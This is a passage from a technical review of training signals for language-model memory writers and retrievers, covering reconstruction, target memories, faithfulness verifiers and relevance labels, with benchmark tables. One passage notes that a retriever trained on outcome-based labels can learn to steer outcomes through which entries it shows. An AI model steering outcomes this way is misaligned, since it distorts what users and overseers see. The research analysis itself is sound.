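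They pretrained several versions for 20,000 steps, on continuation, reconstruction or both, then trained each for another 20,000 steps on question answering. The reader was a frozen Llama model with about a billion weights. They ran the same test on 500xCompressor, an earlier method that uses placeholder tokens. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answers, on the types of question used in training:

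| Method and pretraining | 5× compression | 15× | 51× |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuation | 63.63 | 54.95 | 46.37 |
| SAC, reconstruction | 56.55 | 49.93 | 43.95 |
| SAC, both | 62.04 | 51.73 | 44.69 |
| 500xCompressor, continuation | 53.23 | 49.76 | 44.46 |
| 500xCompressor, both | 55.26 | 49.35 | 43.19 |

For SAC, training on continuation alone was best at every compression level and reconstruction alone was worst. For 500xCompressor, adding reconstruction raised scores by about 2 points at 5× compression and lowered them by about 1.3 at 51×, but made almost no difference on unfamiliar question datasets.

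Liu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction uses limited space on tokens that no question will need. They also found that the gradients of the two losses soon became nearly perpendicular, and argue from this that the losses interfere. The second explanation is less convincing, because a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients leaves the other loss roughly unchanged. Every version also learned from answers before the test, so the scores measure which pretraining gives a better start. A writer trained only to reconstruct might do considerably worse.

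The memory layers allow a cleaner comparison, because Tandon and colleagues changed the loss while keeping most of the design. Their 760-million-weight test model had an average prediction loss of 2.827 without test-time memory. Adding a simplified key-value memory reduced the loss to 2.819, and replacing that memory's recall loss with next-token prediction reduced it to 2.806, more than doubling the improvement over no memory. They treat differences of 0.001 as insignificant. It is unsurprising that the memory loss matching the test did better, but the result does show that good recall of keys and values is a poor substitute for good predictions.

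Neither loss produced a memory that could recall an isolated fact. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in up to 128,000 tokens of text and tested models with 3 billion weights that could attend directly to only the latest 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the key-value model found the key 1% of the time and the next-token model 6%, compared with 7% for a model with the same window and no other memory, and 99% for a model with full attention. The recall loss covers only the pairs that the layer is currently writing, so it does not penalise later updates for erasing older pairs. The next-token model failed because a pass key unrelated to the surrounding text does not help to predict that text. The same model had a lower average loss than full attention on long books, but a nut allergy mentioned in session 1 is more like the pass key than like the plot of a novel.

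### Where reconstruction wins

The Dreamer experiments suggest the opposite. The DreamerV2 paper tested whether Dreamer's world model, its memory writer, depends more on reconstructing images or on predicting rewards. It blocked one signal at a time on 55 Atari games, scored each game as a share of the human world record, capped at 1, and averaged the results.

| Signals that shape the world model | Average score | Games better / worse / tied against the full agent |
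|---|---|---|
| Images and rewards | 0.25 | – |
| Images only | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time blocking value predictions along with rewards. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, draws the same conclusion. The developers suggest that later versions could learn their world models from data without rewards.

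These ablations do not compare reconstruction with end-task training. The blocked signal trained the world model to predict rewards, and the policy's gradients never reached the world model in any version. MuZero, an agent that learns its model only from rewards, values and other task-specific signals, also plays Atari very well. The DreamerV2 paper estimates that training MuZero on one game would take more than two months on a single graphics processor, compared with ten days for DreamerV2. A reward is one number per step, and in many games it is usually zero, while each image provides 4,096 pixels to learn from.

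Dreamer needed far more feedback than rewards alone could give it, but that feedback did not have to come from reconstructing images. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) drops the image decoder and trains its representation to avoid redundancy. On average it kept up with agents that reconstruct images on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot manipulation tasks, some with small objects. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains the model to predict the encoder's next output and reports better results on navigation tasks that need long memory. According to its ablations, the gain comes from predicting the next step.

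With text, pretraining on both reconstruction and continuation clearly helped Ge and colleagues' autoencoder. GPT-4 preferred the pretrained version in 60.4% of cases and a version trained only on answers in 9.5%. A pretrained version with 64 slots slightly outperformed one with 128 slots but without pretraining. Much of this benefit came from pretraining in general, because versions pretrained on only one of the two losses came much closer to the version pretrained on both. Using both losses beat reconstruction alone by 36.4% to 28.5%, and continuation alone by 35.1% to 24.9%.

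Removing the reconstruction objective from *SARA* (2025), a question-answering system that combines retrieved text with compressed vectors, lowered F1 by 7 to 9 points on every dataset, the largest drop in its ablations. *Latent Context Compilation* also found reconstruction necessary for fine detail, because training on unrelated questions did not make the memory retain it. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) compresses each document or image into a single vector that also serves as a search key. It adds reconstruction because a vector trained only for search could identify its source but hold little content for the reader model to use.

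### Memorilla: reconstruction in one experiment, reward in another

In *MEMORILLA*, Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of memory module both ways, but on different tasks. A frozen encoder turns each stored document into one vector. When a question arrives, the module reads all the vectors and produces 16 memory tokens for a frozen language model. Because the module sees the question before producing the tokens, it works as both a writer and a retriever.

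For question answering, training began with 1.98 million Wikipedia passages. The module had to keep enough of each passage for the language model to paraphrase it, which rewards preserving meaning rather than exact wording. It then trained on 1.34 million reading, question-answering and summarising examples, and finally on the training data of the eight test benchmarks. On FactKG, a test of factual claims, it scored 84.33%, compared with 80.43% for the language model with all the documents in its context. It handled names less well. On questions about books and film scripts, it beat ordinary text retrieval by 7 points on "how" questions but trailed it by 3.5 points on "who" questions.

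For TextWorld, a set of text games with up to 65 rooms, Fallahpour and colleagues retrained the module from random weights, using only the game's reward. The language model received eight memory tokens in addition to the text of its history. Its success rate was 18.6% with the history alone, 24.2% with the trained module, and 15.3% with an untrained one, so the gain came from training and not from the extra tokens. With the trained module, the agent also spent less time circling through rooms it had already explored.

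These results do not show which signal trains a better writer. The TextWorld experiment had no module trained on reconstruction, and it used a smaller language model and fewer memory tokens. The experiment shows that reward alone can train a useful memory module from scratch when the games are short (at most 50 turns) and the original history stays available. *Mem-W* (2026), a memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses both signals. Its compressor first learns to make a frozen agent behave as it would with the full history, then trains on whether the agent finished the task.

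### What separates the two groups

Much of the difference in how well reconstruction did comes from the training signal it was compared with. In Dreamer, it far outperformed a sparse reward. It did worse than continuation in SAC and next-token prediction in the memory layers, because those losses also give feedback on every token and are closer to what the reader has to do.

The tokens each writer starts from may also explain why reconstruction helped the in-context autoencoder and hurt SAC. The autoencoder starts from placeholder tokens that have no meaning to the decoder at first, and reconstruction quickly teaches the encoder to produce vectors the decoder can use. SAC's anchors are real tokens from the passage, so the decoder can already interpret them to some extent.

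The third factor is how much the writer has to leave out. At fivefold compression most of a passage fits, so a reconstructor rarely has to choose between keeping a train story and keeping an allergy. It constantly has to make that choice at 51×, where adding reconstruction made 500xCompressor worse. An assistant that condenses a year of conversations into a page of notes may have to compress them several hundredfold, and hardly any of these experiments tested reconstruction at that level of compression.

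## Note-takers trained to match a target memory or pass a faithfulness check

Reconstruction gives a writer no guidance on which facts to keep when space runs short. Developers can provide some by deciding in advance what a good memory of each conversation would contain, then rewarding the writer for matching this target. Or they can skip the target and have another language model check each note against the conversation. Both scores are local and work on ordinary text notes like those in the travel example. A target makes missing facts easy to detect, but someone has to choose what goes into it. A checking model is good at spotting invented claims but often misses omissions.

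### Conversations written to fit their memories

In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a memory writer for personal assistants entirely on target memories. The memory is a list of dated, one-sentence facts. After each conversation, the writer can search the list for related entries before adding new facts or updating old ones.

Earlier developers had rewarded their writers when a reader answered questions correctly from the memory. Zhang and colleagues objected that the reader sometimes fails for reasons of its own, and that no set of questions covers everything a memory should hold. Real conversations do not come with a list of correct memory updates, so they had a language model generate conversations that did:

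1. The model expanded a short description of a person into a detailed profile and a starting memory.
2. It invented 25 dated events spread over one to three years of the person's life.
3. For each event, it wrote the entries that a good writer should add or update, each with a few short keywords.
4. It wrote a conversation in which the person mentions all of these facts to an assistant.

Because the memories were written before the conversation, the target was correct as long as the model followed its instructions. The process started from 300 people and produced 7,500 conversations. The instructions for the last step also banned any concrete detail from outside the supplied facts, profile and events, so a conversation contained few new facts that the writer should leave out, whereas real chats contain many.

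During training, the writer started each session with the correct earlier memory instead of one it had built itself, and it was rewarded only for that session's updates, as a purely local objective requires. As a result, it was not trained to work with its own mistakes from earlier sessions.

### Matching entries and counting keywords

Adding a fact and updating an old entry can leave the memory with the same content, which makes the writer's edits hard to grade one by one. DeltaMem's reward compares the finished memories instead.

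1. The software sets aside any entries that are identical in the writer's memory and the target.
2. It turns each remaining entry into a vector and measures how similar each of the writer's entries is to each target entry. It then pairs them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and rejects pairs with a similarity below 0.75.
3. Each pair gets a score, which is the share of the target entry's keywords that appear word for word in the writer's entry.
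4. The sum of these scores, $S$, serves as the number of correct entries.

If $n_p$ is the number of entries from the writer and $n_t$ the number in the target, precision, recall and their combination, F1, are

$$P = \frac{S}{n_p}, \qquad R = \frac{S}{n_t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2S}{n_p + n_t}$$

Precision falls when the writer stores things that are not in the target, and recall falls when it leaves out things that are in the target. Zhang and colleagues call both measures soft because a pair can count as partly correct.

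Suppose the target for session 1 of the travel example has four entries: the nut allergy, the window seat, the dislike of early departures and the sister. The writer produces three entries. The one on the window seat contains all the keywords and scores 1.0, the one on departures contains one of two keywords and scores 0.5, and the one on hotel breakfasts matches nothing. $S$ is then 1.5, so precision is 1.5/3 = 0.5, recall is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and F1 is about 0.43.

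The full reward is

$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{retrieval}} + 0.8\, F_1$$

The format reward is 1 if the writer followed the required pattern of reasoning and searching, and the retrieval reward is 1 if its searches found the old entries it needed. A writer that earned both would get a total reward of about 0.54 for this session. In actual training, the total reward levelled off at around 0.75. That implies an F1 of about 0.69 if the writer earned both small rewards in full, so even a trained writer fell short of matching its targets.

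Here the writer missed the allergy and the sister. Adding a perfect entry for either would raise F1 to 5/8, or about 0.63. If it had stored the allergy and missed the window seat, F1 would still be 0.43, because the formula doesn't weight facts by importance.

A score can take importance into account. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for errors in memory systems, gave each reference memory $i$ an importance weight $w_i$ and defined a weighted recall:

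$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the system stored the memory, 0.5 if it stored part of it, and 0 if it missed it. With a weight of 3 for the allergy and 1 for everything else, the note above scores 1.5/6 = 0.25. A note with the allergy in place of the window seat scores 3.5/6, or about 0.58. Zhang and colleagues used HaluMem's method for building user profiles but left importance weights out of their reward.

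The keyword check is also literal, so "cannot eat nuts" gets no credit for the keyword "nut allergy", but "has no nut allergy" gets full credit if the software pairs it with the right entry.

### Better notes, slightly better answers

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 4 and 8 billion weights. These are the 8-billion model's scores, as percentages:

| Test | Before training | After training |
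|---|---|---|
| HaluMem: extracting memories (F1) | 68.0 | 80.7 |
| HaluMem: updating memories | 31.8 | 41.5 |
| HaluMem: answering questions | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| LoCoMo: answers, graded by a language model | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| PersonaMem: personalised multiple choice | 57.1 | 63.6 |

Every score rose, although the training didn't involve a reader. The extraction score rose by 12.6 points, while the question-answering score on the same conversations rose by only 3.9. The extraction test compares a list of memories with a reference list, much as the training reward does, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

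Almost all the improvement in answers came from fewer wrong or invented ones, whose share fell from 23.9% to 20.2%. The share of questions that went unanswered because a memory was missing barely changed, from 13.6% to 13.4%. The writer was storing many more of the reference facts, but few of the added facts answered questions that had previously gone unanswered. The added facts may have been mostly minor, since even an untrained system tends to store the important ones first. Mem0, a commercial memory system that Chen and colleagues tested, captured 43% of the reference memories, or 65% when the memories were weighted by importance.

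MemOS, which several of HaluMem's authors helped to build, has the best question-answering score on HaluMem, but DeltaMem's comparison does not include it. MemOS answered 67.2% of questions correctly. It stored about 72,000 entries from conversations with about 15,000 reference memories, and it accepted more than half of the false memories that Chen and colleagues had planted in the assistant's replies. DeltaMem's precision term would penalize storing nearly everything, even though doing so seems to help with answering questions.

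To test the keyword check, Zhang and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model with each pair scored by vector similarity alone. It scored about 3 points lower overall on PersonaMem than the keyword version, with the clearest losses on questions about facts the user had shared. But the keyword version was worse at applying what it knew about a user to new situations. They suspect that more detailed memories make the reader overconfident. In the main results, training also raised the 8-billion model's score for recalling facts, from 64.7 to 76.5, but lowered its score on new situations from 69.0 to 66.7. The 4-billion model improved on both.

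### The uncontrolled comparison with Memory-R1

On LoCoMo, DeltaMem's 8-billion-parameter writer scored 71.0 before training and 75.1 after training on target memories. Zhang and colleagues list 62.3 for Memory-R1, whose writer learned from whether a reader's answers were correct. Nearly nine points of DeltaMem's 13-point lead therefore come from something other than the training signal.

The systems also differ in their models and training data. DeltaMem's writer started from a newer language model, and its reader was GPT-4o-mini, while Memory-R1 used a 7-billion-weight reader trained as part of the system. DeltaMem was trained on thousands of synthetic sessions and Memory-R1 on only 152 questions, but those questions came from LoCoMo, the benchmark used for testing. The 62.3 also seems to be an error, because *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that score for questions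 that need only one fact, and 61.5 overall.

In a closer comparison, Yan and colleagues trained a second version of their system on the same data to imitate runs by GPT-5, with no reward for correct answers. This version scored 61.1 with Qwen as the base model and 58.8 with Llama, compared with 61.5 and 62.7 for the outcome-trained version. The reader's training changed along with the writer's, so these differences can't be attributed to the writer's training alone.

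### TRUSTMEM adds a checker to the task reward

*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) trains its memory writer without target memories. The writer reads a long text in chunks and edits its memory after each one. A frozen language model, called the verifier, then scores the edit from 0 to 1. It receives the chunk, the edit and the entries the edit touched, and is instructed to check that the edit keeps the chunk's important information, leaves valid old entries intact and adds nothing that the chunk or the old memory does not support.

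A faulty edit loses points straight away, even if no later question would have exposed it. The writer's total reward for an edit is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well a fixed reader does with the final memory, and $R_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's score. The other terms reward executable edits, specific content and a compact memory.

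Because a language model's scores may be poorly calibrated, Yang and colleagues also use them as rankings. The writer produces eight alternative edits for each chunk. If the verifier's highest and lowest scores are far enough apart, an additional loss makes the highest-scoring edit more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

The task term has ten times the verifier's weight in this reward, so the writer can still gain by influencing what the reader does. By the grades set out earlier, TRUSTMEM is a frozen-reader system with a local check added. The ablations, run on held-out data from the same sources as the training set, show that the check is valuable:

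| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.3 |
| Verifier's score in the reward, no ranking | 60.3 |
| No verifier reward | 58.7 |
| No reward for compactness | 61.8 |
| No reward for executable edits | 54.0 |

Yang and colleagues always kept the task reward, so their results show that checking each edit improves training on outcomes, but not how good a writer would become if trained with the verifier alone.

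Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, ran that missing test with a different local score. Theirs estimates how much a new entry tells about the current session beyond what the memory already holds. The software turns the session, the new entry and related old entries into vectors, and removes from the first two whatever the old entries already account for. The score is the similarity between what remains of the session and what remains of the new entry. They trained writers with 4 billion weights on this score, on correct answers from a fixed reader, or on both, and tested them on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories:

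| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.25 |
| Local information score | 45.00 |
| Correct answers | 56.50 |
| Both | 67.00 |

Training on the local score alone made the writer worse than no training, with accuracy on questions that combined several sessions falling from 40.4% to 27.7%. The same score added more than 10 points when combined with the answer reward. Like reconstruction, the local score rewards new information whether or not anyone will need it. DeltaMem's writer improved without any outcome reward, probably because its target lists already reflected a judgement about what is worth storing. A faithfulness check contains less of that judgement than a target list, so CMI-Mem's result suggests that training on such a check alone is risky.

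DeltaMem and TRUSTMEM both trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 writer, so their results on HaluMem can be roughly compared. DeltaMem answered 65.6% of questions correctly and TRUSTMEM 55.2%, but TRUSTMEM was better at updating old memories, by 46.8% to 38.9%. DeltaMem was trained on conversations modelled partly on HaluMem's, while TRUSTMEM was trained on a mixture of encyclopedia passages, books, medical abstracts and other texts. That difference could easily account for the gap in answers.

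### Why judges overlook omissions

Most faithfulness judges, including TRUSTMEM's verifier, are general-purpose language models given instructions rather than trained for the job. *Mem-α* (2025), an earlier system, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as its judge, with a separate prompt for each type of memory. The judge returned a verdict of valid or invalid and a list of problems.

*All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains its judge in two stages. The judge first learns to reproduce scores that fixed rules give each step of a memory writer's run, based on how much of the known evidence the step covers and where its content came from. It then trains on pairs of runs, one better than the other, because the rules cannot measure whether a step made sense at that point. Its training material includes the evidence that the final answer depends on, so it learns to favor what was needed to answer a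 particular question and is not purely a faithfulness checker.

Language-model judges are much better at finding false additions than missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measured how well they could tell clean AI-written clinical notes from flawed versions, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Across eight judge designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A judge that gave only a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness scored exactly 0.5 on omissions.

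The best design judged completeness as well as faithfulness, gave a graded score and sampled eight judgements for each note, but it still reached only 0.63. It reached 0.69 when a fact had disappeared completely, but 0.53 when the note had stated the fact twice and lost one of the statements. It did better with critical facts (0.68) than with peripheral ones (0.57), but it still often missed critical omissions.

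Omissions are harder for a judge to find than additions. The judge can check an addition by looking for the claim in the source, but to find an omission it has to decide which facts from the source belong in the note and then look for each one. A target memory already lists those facts, so DeltaMem's recall term can penalise a missing allergy that a faithfulness judge would probably overlook.

A reward for faithfulness alone also favours writers that store very little. In Yang and colleagues' HaluMem results, the AtomMem system has the highest accuracy (87.5% of what it stored was right) but found only 0.28% of the reference memories.

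TRUSTMEM's verifier is instructed to check coverage, but its writer still leaves a lot out. On HaluMem, the writer missed 43% of the reference memories, though it found more than the other systems in the same comparison. When GPT-4o-mini judged individual edits on other data, it found a major omission in 8.08% of them, a corrupted fact in 0.14% and an invented one in 0.01%. The 43% and 8% aren't directly comparable because the data and standards differ. If GPT-4o-mini overlooks omissions as the judges of clinical notes did, the true share of edits with a major omission is higher than 8%.

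### Who decides what belongs in the target

DeltaMem's designers used prompts to set the mix of facts in its training data. For each person's 25 events, the prompts specify two or three changes in health, two or three in career, three or four in relationships and six or seven in preferences. Another prompt requires six to ten further facts per event, including plans, opinions and product details. In one sample conversation, the user talks about swapping a university hoodie for a bomber jacket on cool evenings. Since every target entry counts equally, a writer trained on this mixture gets far more practice and reward from recording tastes and daily routines than from recording changes in health.

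These choices amount to a forecast by the designers and their language model of what readers will need. No reader's behaviour affects the forecast, and if it is wrong, the reward will not show the error. For example, if the target omits the allergy, a writer that stores it loses precision.

Eight annotators reviewed more than half of the sessions in the smaller of HaluMem's two datasets and judged 95.7% of the items correct. This kind of review can confirm that a reference memory follows from the conversation, but not that a reader will need that memory a year later.

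Judges without a target memory also have to make forecasts. TRUSTMEM's verifier has to decide which information in a chunk is worth writing down. The prompt for the separate evaluation calls for a more explicit forecast, because it defines an omission partly by whether a future assistant would probably answer wrongly, or fail the benchmark, without the missing fact. This kind of forecast resembles the overseer's approval in MONA.

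Training on outcomes also requires designers to forecast what information will be needed, but they do so by choosing training questions rather than a target list. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a writer rewarded for correct answers learns to store whatever the training questions cover. If the questions are mostly about facts, it may store too little for summaries or for inferring preferences. Asking more questions gives the writer more frequent feedback, but what it learns to store still depends on what they cover.

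Designers can forecast exactly what an agent will need to remember when they control what happens later in the task. For *STAMP*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built simulated phone apps in which one screen shows a detail, such as a price or a verification code, that the agent needs at a later step, when it no longer has the earlier screenshot. Because their software planted the detail, the designers know what the agent should write down and when.

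They first trained an agent to imitate successful runs that included the correct notes. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and up to 0.3 for complete notes. Task success on their own benchmark rose from 44.9% to 74.3% after imitation and to 75.3% after reinforcement learning. The imitation stage taught actions as well as notes, and no experiment separated the reward for notes from the reward for finishing, so the value of the target notes alone is unknown.

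Good notes were also not enough for success. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to write down anything it might need, recorded 95.2% of the required details but finished only 59.1% of the tasks. The trained agent recorded 77.9% of the details and finished 75.3% of the tasks.

Developers of a travel assistant could script practice trips the same way, with an allergy in session 1 and a restaurant in session 9. The writer would learn to keep allergies, but it would learn little about needs the scripts left out.

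## Retrievers trained on relevance labels

A retriever selects entries after the request has arrived, so its designers have to predict less than a memory writer's designers do. For the Lisbon dinner, it has to rank the allergy entry above an old hotel booking. Developers can train it on example requests, each labelled with the relevant entries. If they fix the labels in advance, the training doesn't use the task's outcome. But relevant text does not always help the model that reads it, so many recent retrievers are trained on labels based on that model's results.

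### A contrastive loss with three entries

The retriever's encoder network turns the request and each stored entry into vectors called embeddings. The retriever then ranks the entries by how similar their embeddings are to the request's.

Contrastive training adjusts the encoder so that a request lands close to a suitable entry (the positive) and further from the others (the negatives). For a request $q$, a positive $d^+$ and a set $\mathcal{D}$ containing the positive and the negatives, the loss is

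$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how much small differences count. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive if the retriever drew one entry at random, favouring similar ones. With a temperature of 0.02, three entries might score as follows for "dinner in Lisbon":

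| Entry | Similarity | Similarity / 0.02 | Probability | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy (positive) | 0.32 | 16 | 0.245 | Up, 0.755 |
| Old Lisbon hotel | 0.34 | 17 | 0.665 | Down, 0.665 |
| Window seat | 0.30 | 15 | 0.090 | Down, 0.090 |

The loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. Training changes the scores of the allergy and hotel entries most, because the retriever currently ranks the hotel entry above the allergy entry. If the allergy entry's score becomes 0.36 and the hotel entry's becomes 0.32, the allergy entry's probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. In practice, developers train on many requests at once and use each request's documents as additional negatives for the others.

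The formula contains no reward, so whether the outcome reaches the retriever depends on how the developers chose the positive.

### Which labels contain the outcome

| Source of the label | Does it depend on what the reader does? |
|---|---|
| A person judges whether the document is relevant | No |
| A person marks the passages that support a known answer (gold evidence) | No |
| The document contains the correct answer | No |
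| A language model judges relevance | No, unless it sees the reader's results |
| A user or agent clicked on the document | Yes |
| The document makes the correct answer more likely from the reader | Yes |
| The reader finishes the task correctly after seeing the document | Yes |

Clicks are biased relevance labels because people can click only on what a system shows them, and they favour whatever is near the top. *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) describes this bias as a key difficulty in learning from clicks. It trains instead on the paths that agents take through documents, though these still record the reader's behaviour.

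In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues trained dense passage retrieval, a retriever for question answering, with a contrastive loss. The positive examples were passages that human annotators had selected or that contained the answer. Atlas (2023) and REPLUG (2024) instead trained their retrievers on how likely the reader was to produce the correct answer from each passage. Atlas also trained the reader, which REPLUG kept fixed.

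*BRIDGE* (2026) still uses a likelihood of this kind, alongside credit from the outcomes of reinforcement learning. Its likelihood loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{d} P(d \mid q)\; p(y \mid q, d)$$

where $P(d \mid q)$ is the retriever's probability for a document and $p(y \mid q, d)$ is the reader's probability of giving the correct answer $y$ after seeing it.

Suppose the correct answer is a nut-safe restaurant, and the reader's probability of naming it is 0.8 with the allergy entry and 0.1 with either of the others. Starting from the probabilities in the first table, this loss pulls the allergy entry from 0.245 towards 0.72. Now suppose the developers take their "correct" answers from bookings that earned good ratings, and this raises the reader's probability of giving the "correct" answer with the hotel entry to 0.9. The loss then pulls the hotel entry from 0.665 towards 0.75 and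 leaves the allergy entry at about 0.245. A retriever trained on such labels can learn outcome-steering through its choice of which entries to show, as a writer can through its choice of what to store.

### How well relevance predicts usefulness

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested whether a retriever that scores well on relevance labels also leads to good answers. It compared several kinds of label with a new one, eRAG, which gives the reader one document at a time and scores each document by the resulting answer. The table shows the correlation between each kind of label and the reader's performance with 50 documents, measured by Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Each figure uses the best of several ways of combining the labels into one score.

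| Label | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relevance labels | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Relevance judged by a language model | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Document contains the answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Reader's own result (eRAG) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The comparison puts human labels at a disadvantage because they applied to whole documents, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a relevant document as relevant. The reader also had only 60 million weights, and the language-model judge was a 7-billion-weight model from 2023.

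Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used larger readers and passages that people had chosen individually. They called a passage useful to a model if the model answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. These are two of the models' accuracies on Natural Questions:

| Evidence given to the reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
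| None | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Top 20 passages by similarity | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Passages chosen by people | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Useful passages from both sets | 80.3% | 82.2% |

Replacing similarity with human choices closed a little over half of the gap to the last row. No real retriever could be expected to match that row, because the researchers picked its passages after checking which ones produced correct answers.

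Only about half of the human-chosen passages counted as useful to a given model on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Part of the shortfall comes from the definition, under which no passage can be useful to a model that already knows the answer. The four models in the study answered between 25% and 36% of Natural Questions without help. A model cannot know a particular traveller's allergy from its training, so relevance may predict usefulness better for personal memory than for trivia.

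Each model did best with passages that had helped it, next best with passages people had chosen, and worst with passages that had helped a different model. A retriever trained on one model's results may therefore need retraining when developers replace that model, while human labels should stay useful for longer.

The benefit of utility labels depends on how often similarity search fails to find a useful document. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), a study of retrieval for machine translation, similarity search already found a useful document about 95% of the time on a set of idioms, and training raised this only to 97–98%. Where similarity search was less reliable, contrastive training brought retrieval accuracy to 70.7% and 81.4% in two tests and improved translation quality by about 7%. Contrastive training also consistently outperformed training the retriever jointly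 by reinforcement learning.

### Retrievers for agents that search repeatedly

An agent that searches several times writes its own queries, and no dataset contains correct answers to them. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds labels from two sources. For each query, it collects 20 candidate passages and has a language model score their relevance from 0 to 100. It also lets the agent continue from each passage to a final answer and checks whether that answer is correct. A passage counts as a positive example only if it leads to a correct answer and scores at least 60 for relevance.

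Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the agent got 45.0% of answers exactly right with this retriever. It got 41.7% with E5, the general-purpose retriever they had started from, and 41.8% with REPLUG. In the first of two training rounds, the researchers also tested each label separately with the same agent:

| Retriever | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| E5, no further training | about 39.7% |
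| Trained on final correctness only | 40.6% |
| Trained on relevance only | 41.1% |
| Trained on both | 42.3% |

The relevance label alone produced more than half of the improvement. The language model that judged relevance could see a likely answer to each query, inferred from the agent's run and the known final answer, so the label was not a pure relevance judgement. But it didn't reward a passage for what the agent did next, and it contributed more to the improvement than the label that did.

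Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, took their labels from the documents that a research agent opened. They ran the agent 40,000 times and kept the 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer. A document became a positive if the agent opened it after a search and a language model judged, from the agent's later reasoning, that it had helped. The loss has no term for answer correctness, but correctness still affects the retriever because only runs with correct answers supplied labels.

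Their retriever also learned to give lower ranks to documents the agent had already read and found useful, since reading them again would add little. In the loss, each of these documents counted three times as much as an ordinary negative. In the three-entry example, tripling the hotel entry's weight would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.25. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, the agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with the full retriever and 43.5% without these negatives. An ordinary relevance label cannot make this distinction because it does not record what the reader has already seen. In a memory system, the rule would have to reset between sessions, or the retriever could rank the allergy entry low in session 9 because the reader had used it in session 4.

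Chen and colleagues compared ITER with *AgentIR* (2026), a retriever of the same size that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query. A language model chose AgentIR's positive training examples from candidates that included known correct documents. Across six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR's searches found 5.7 percentage points more of the labelled evidence, but average task success was nearly equal, at 43.3% for AgentIR and 42.8% for ITER. On the other benchmark, which resembled ITER's training data, ITER scored 77.7% and AgentIR 76.7%. None of the individual differences was statistically significant. Finding more of the labelled evidence did not reliably produce more correct answers, but ITER's learning from successful runs gave no clear advantage either.

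### DeferMem scores selection and rewriting separately

*DeferMem* (Yin and Tang, 2026) applies these ideas to conversational memory. The system stores the original messages and decides what matters only once a question arrives. An ordinary similarity search finds the messages closest to the question and adds the surrounding conversation and other stretches on the same topic. A trained language model, the distiller, then lists the messages that bear on the question and rewrites each as a statement that makes sense by itself. A separate reader answers from those statements.

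The distiller's reward has eight parts:

| Check | Maximum | Part of the output it trains |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the right format | 1 | Both |
| The selected messages exist and none is repeated | 1 | Selection |
| Share of the gold messages that it selected | 2 | Selection |
| Share of its selected messages that are gold | 1 | Selection |
| Each selected message has one statement | 1 | Rewriting |
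| The statements are faithful and self-contained | 1 | Rewriting |
| The reader answers correctly | 2 | Rewriting |
| The evidence is not to blame for a wrong answer | 1 | Rewriting |

Suppose two messages are gold for the Lisbon request. A distiller that selects both, plus two irrelevant ones, earns 1 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 out of 5 for selection. If it selects only one of the gold messages, it earns 3, because the reward for a concise selection applies only when no gold message is missing. The scoring strongly favours including too much over leaving something out.

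The selection score depends only on the format and the gold labels, while three of the six points for rewriting depend on the reader's answer. Training applies each score only to the tokens in its own part of the output, so a good answer doesn't directly reward the tokens that select messages. However, one network produces both parts, so the reader's answers still change weights used for selection.

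On LongMemEval-S, a version of the benchmark with histories of about 115,000 tokens, DeferMem answered 70.0% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 62.0% when the reader received the search results directly and even lower, 52.2%, with an untrained distiller. Giving the whole output one combined score reduced accuracy to 65.6%. Yin and Tang did not test a version without the answer reward, so their results do not show how much of the gain depended on outcome information.

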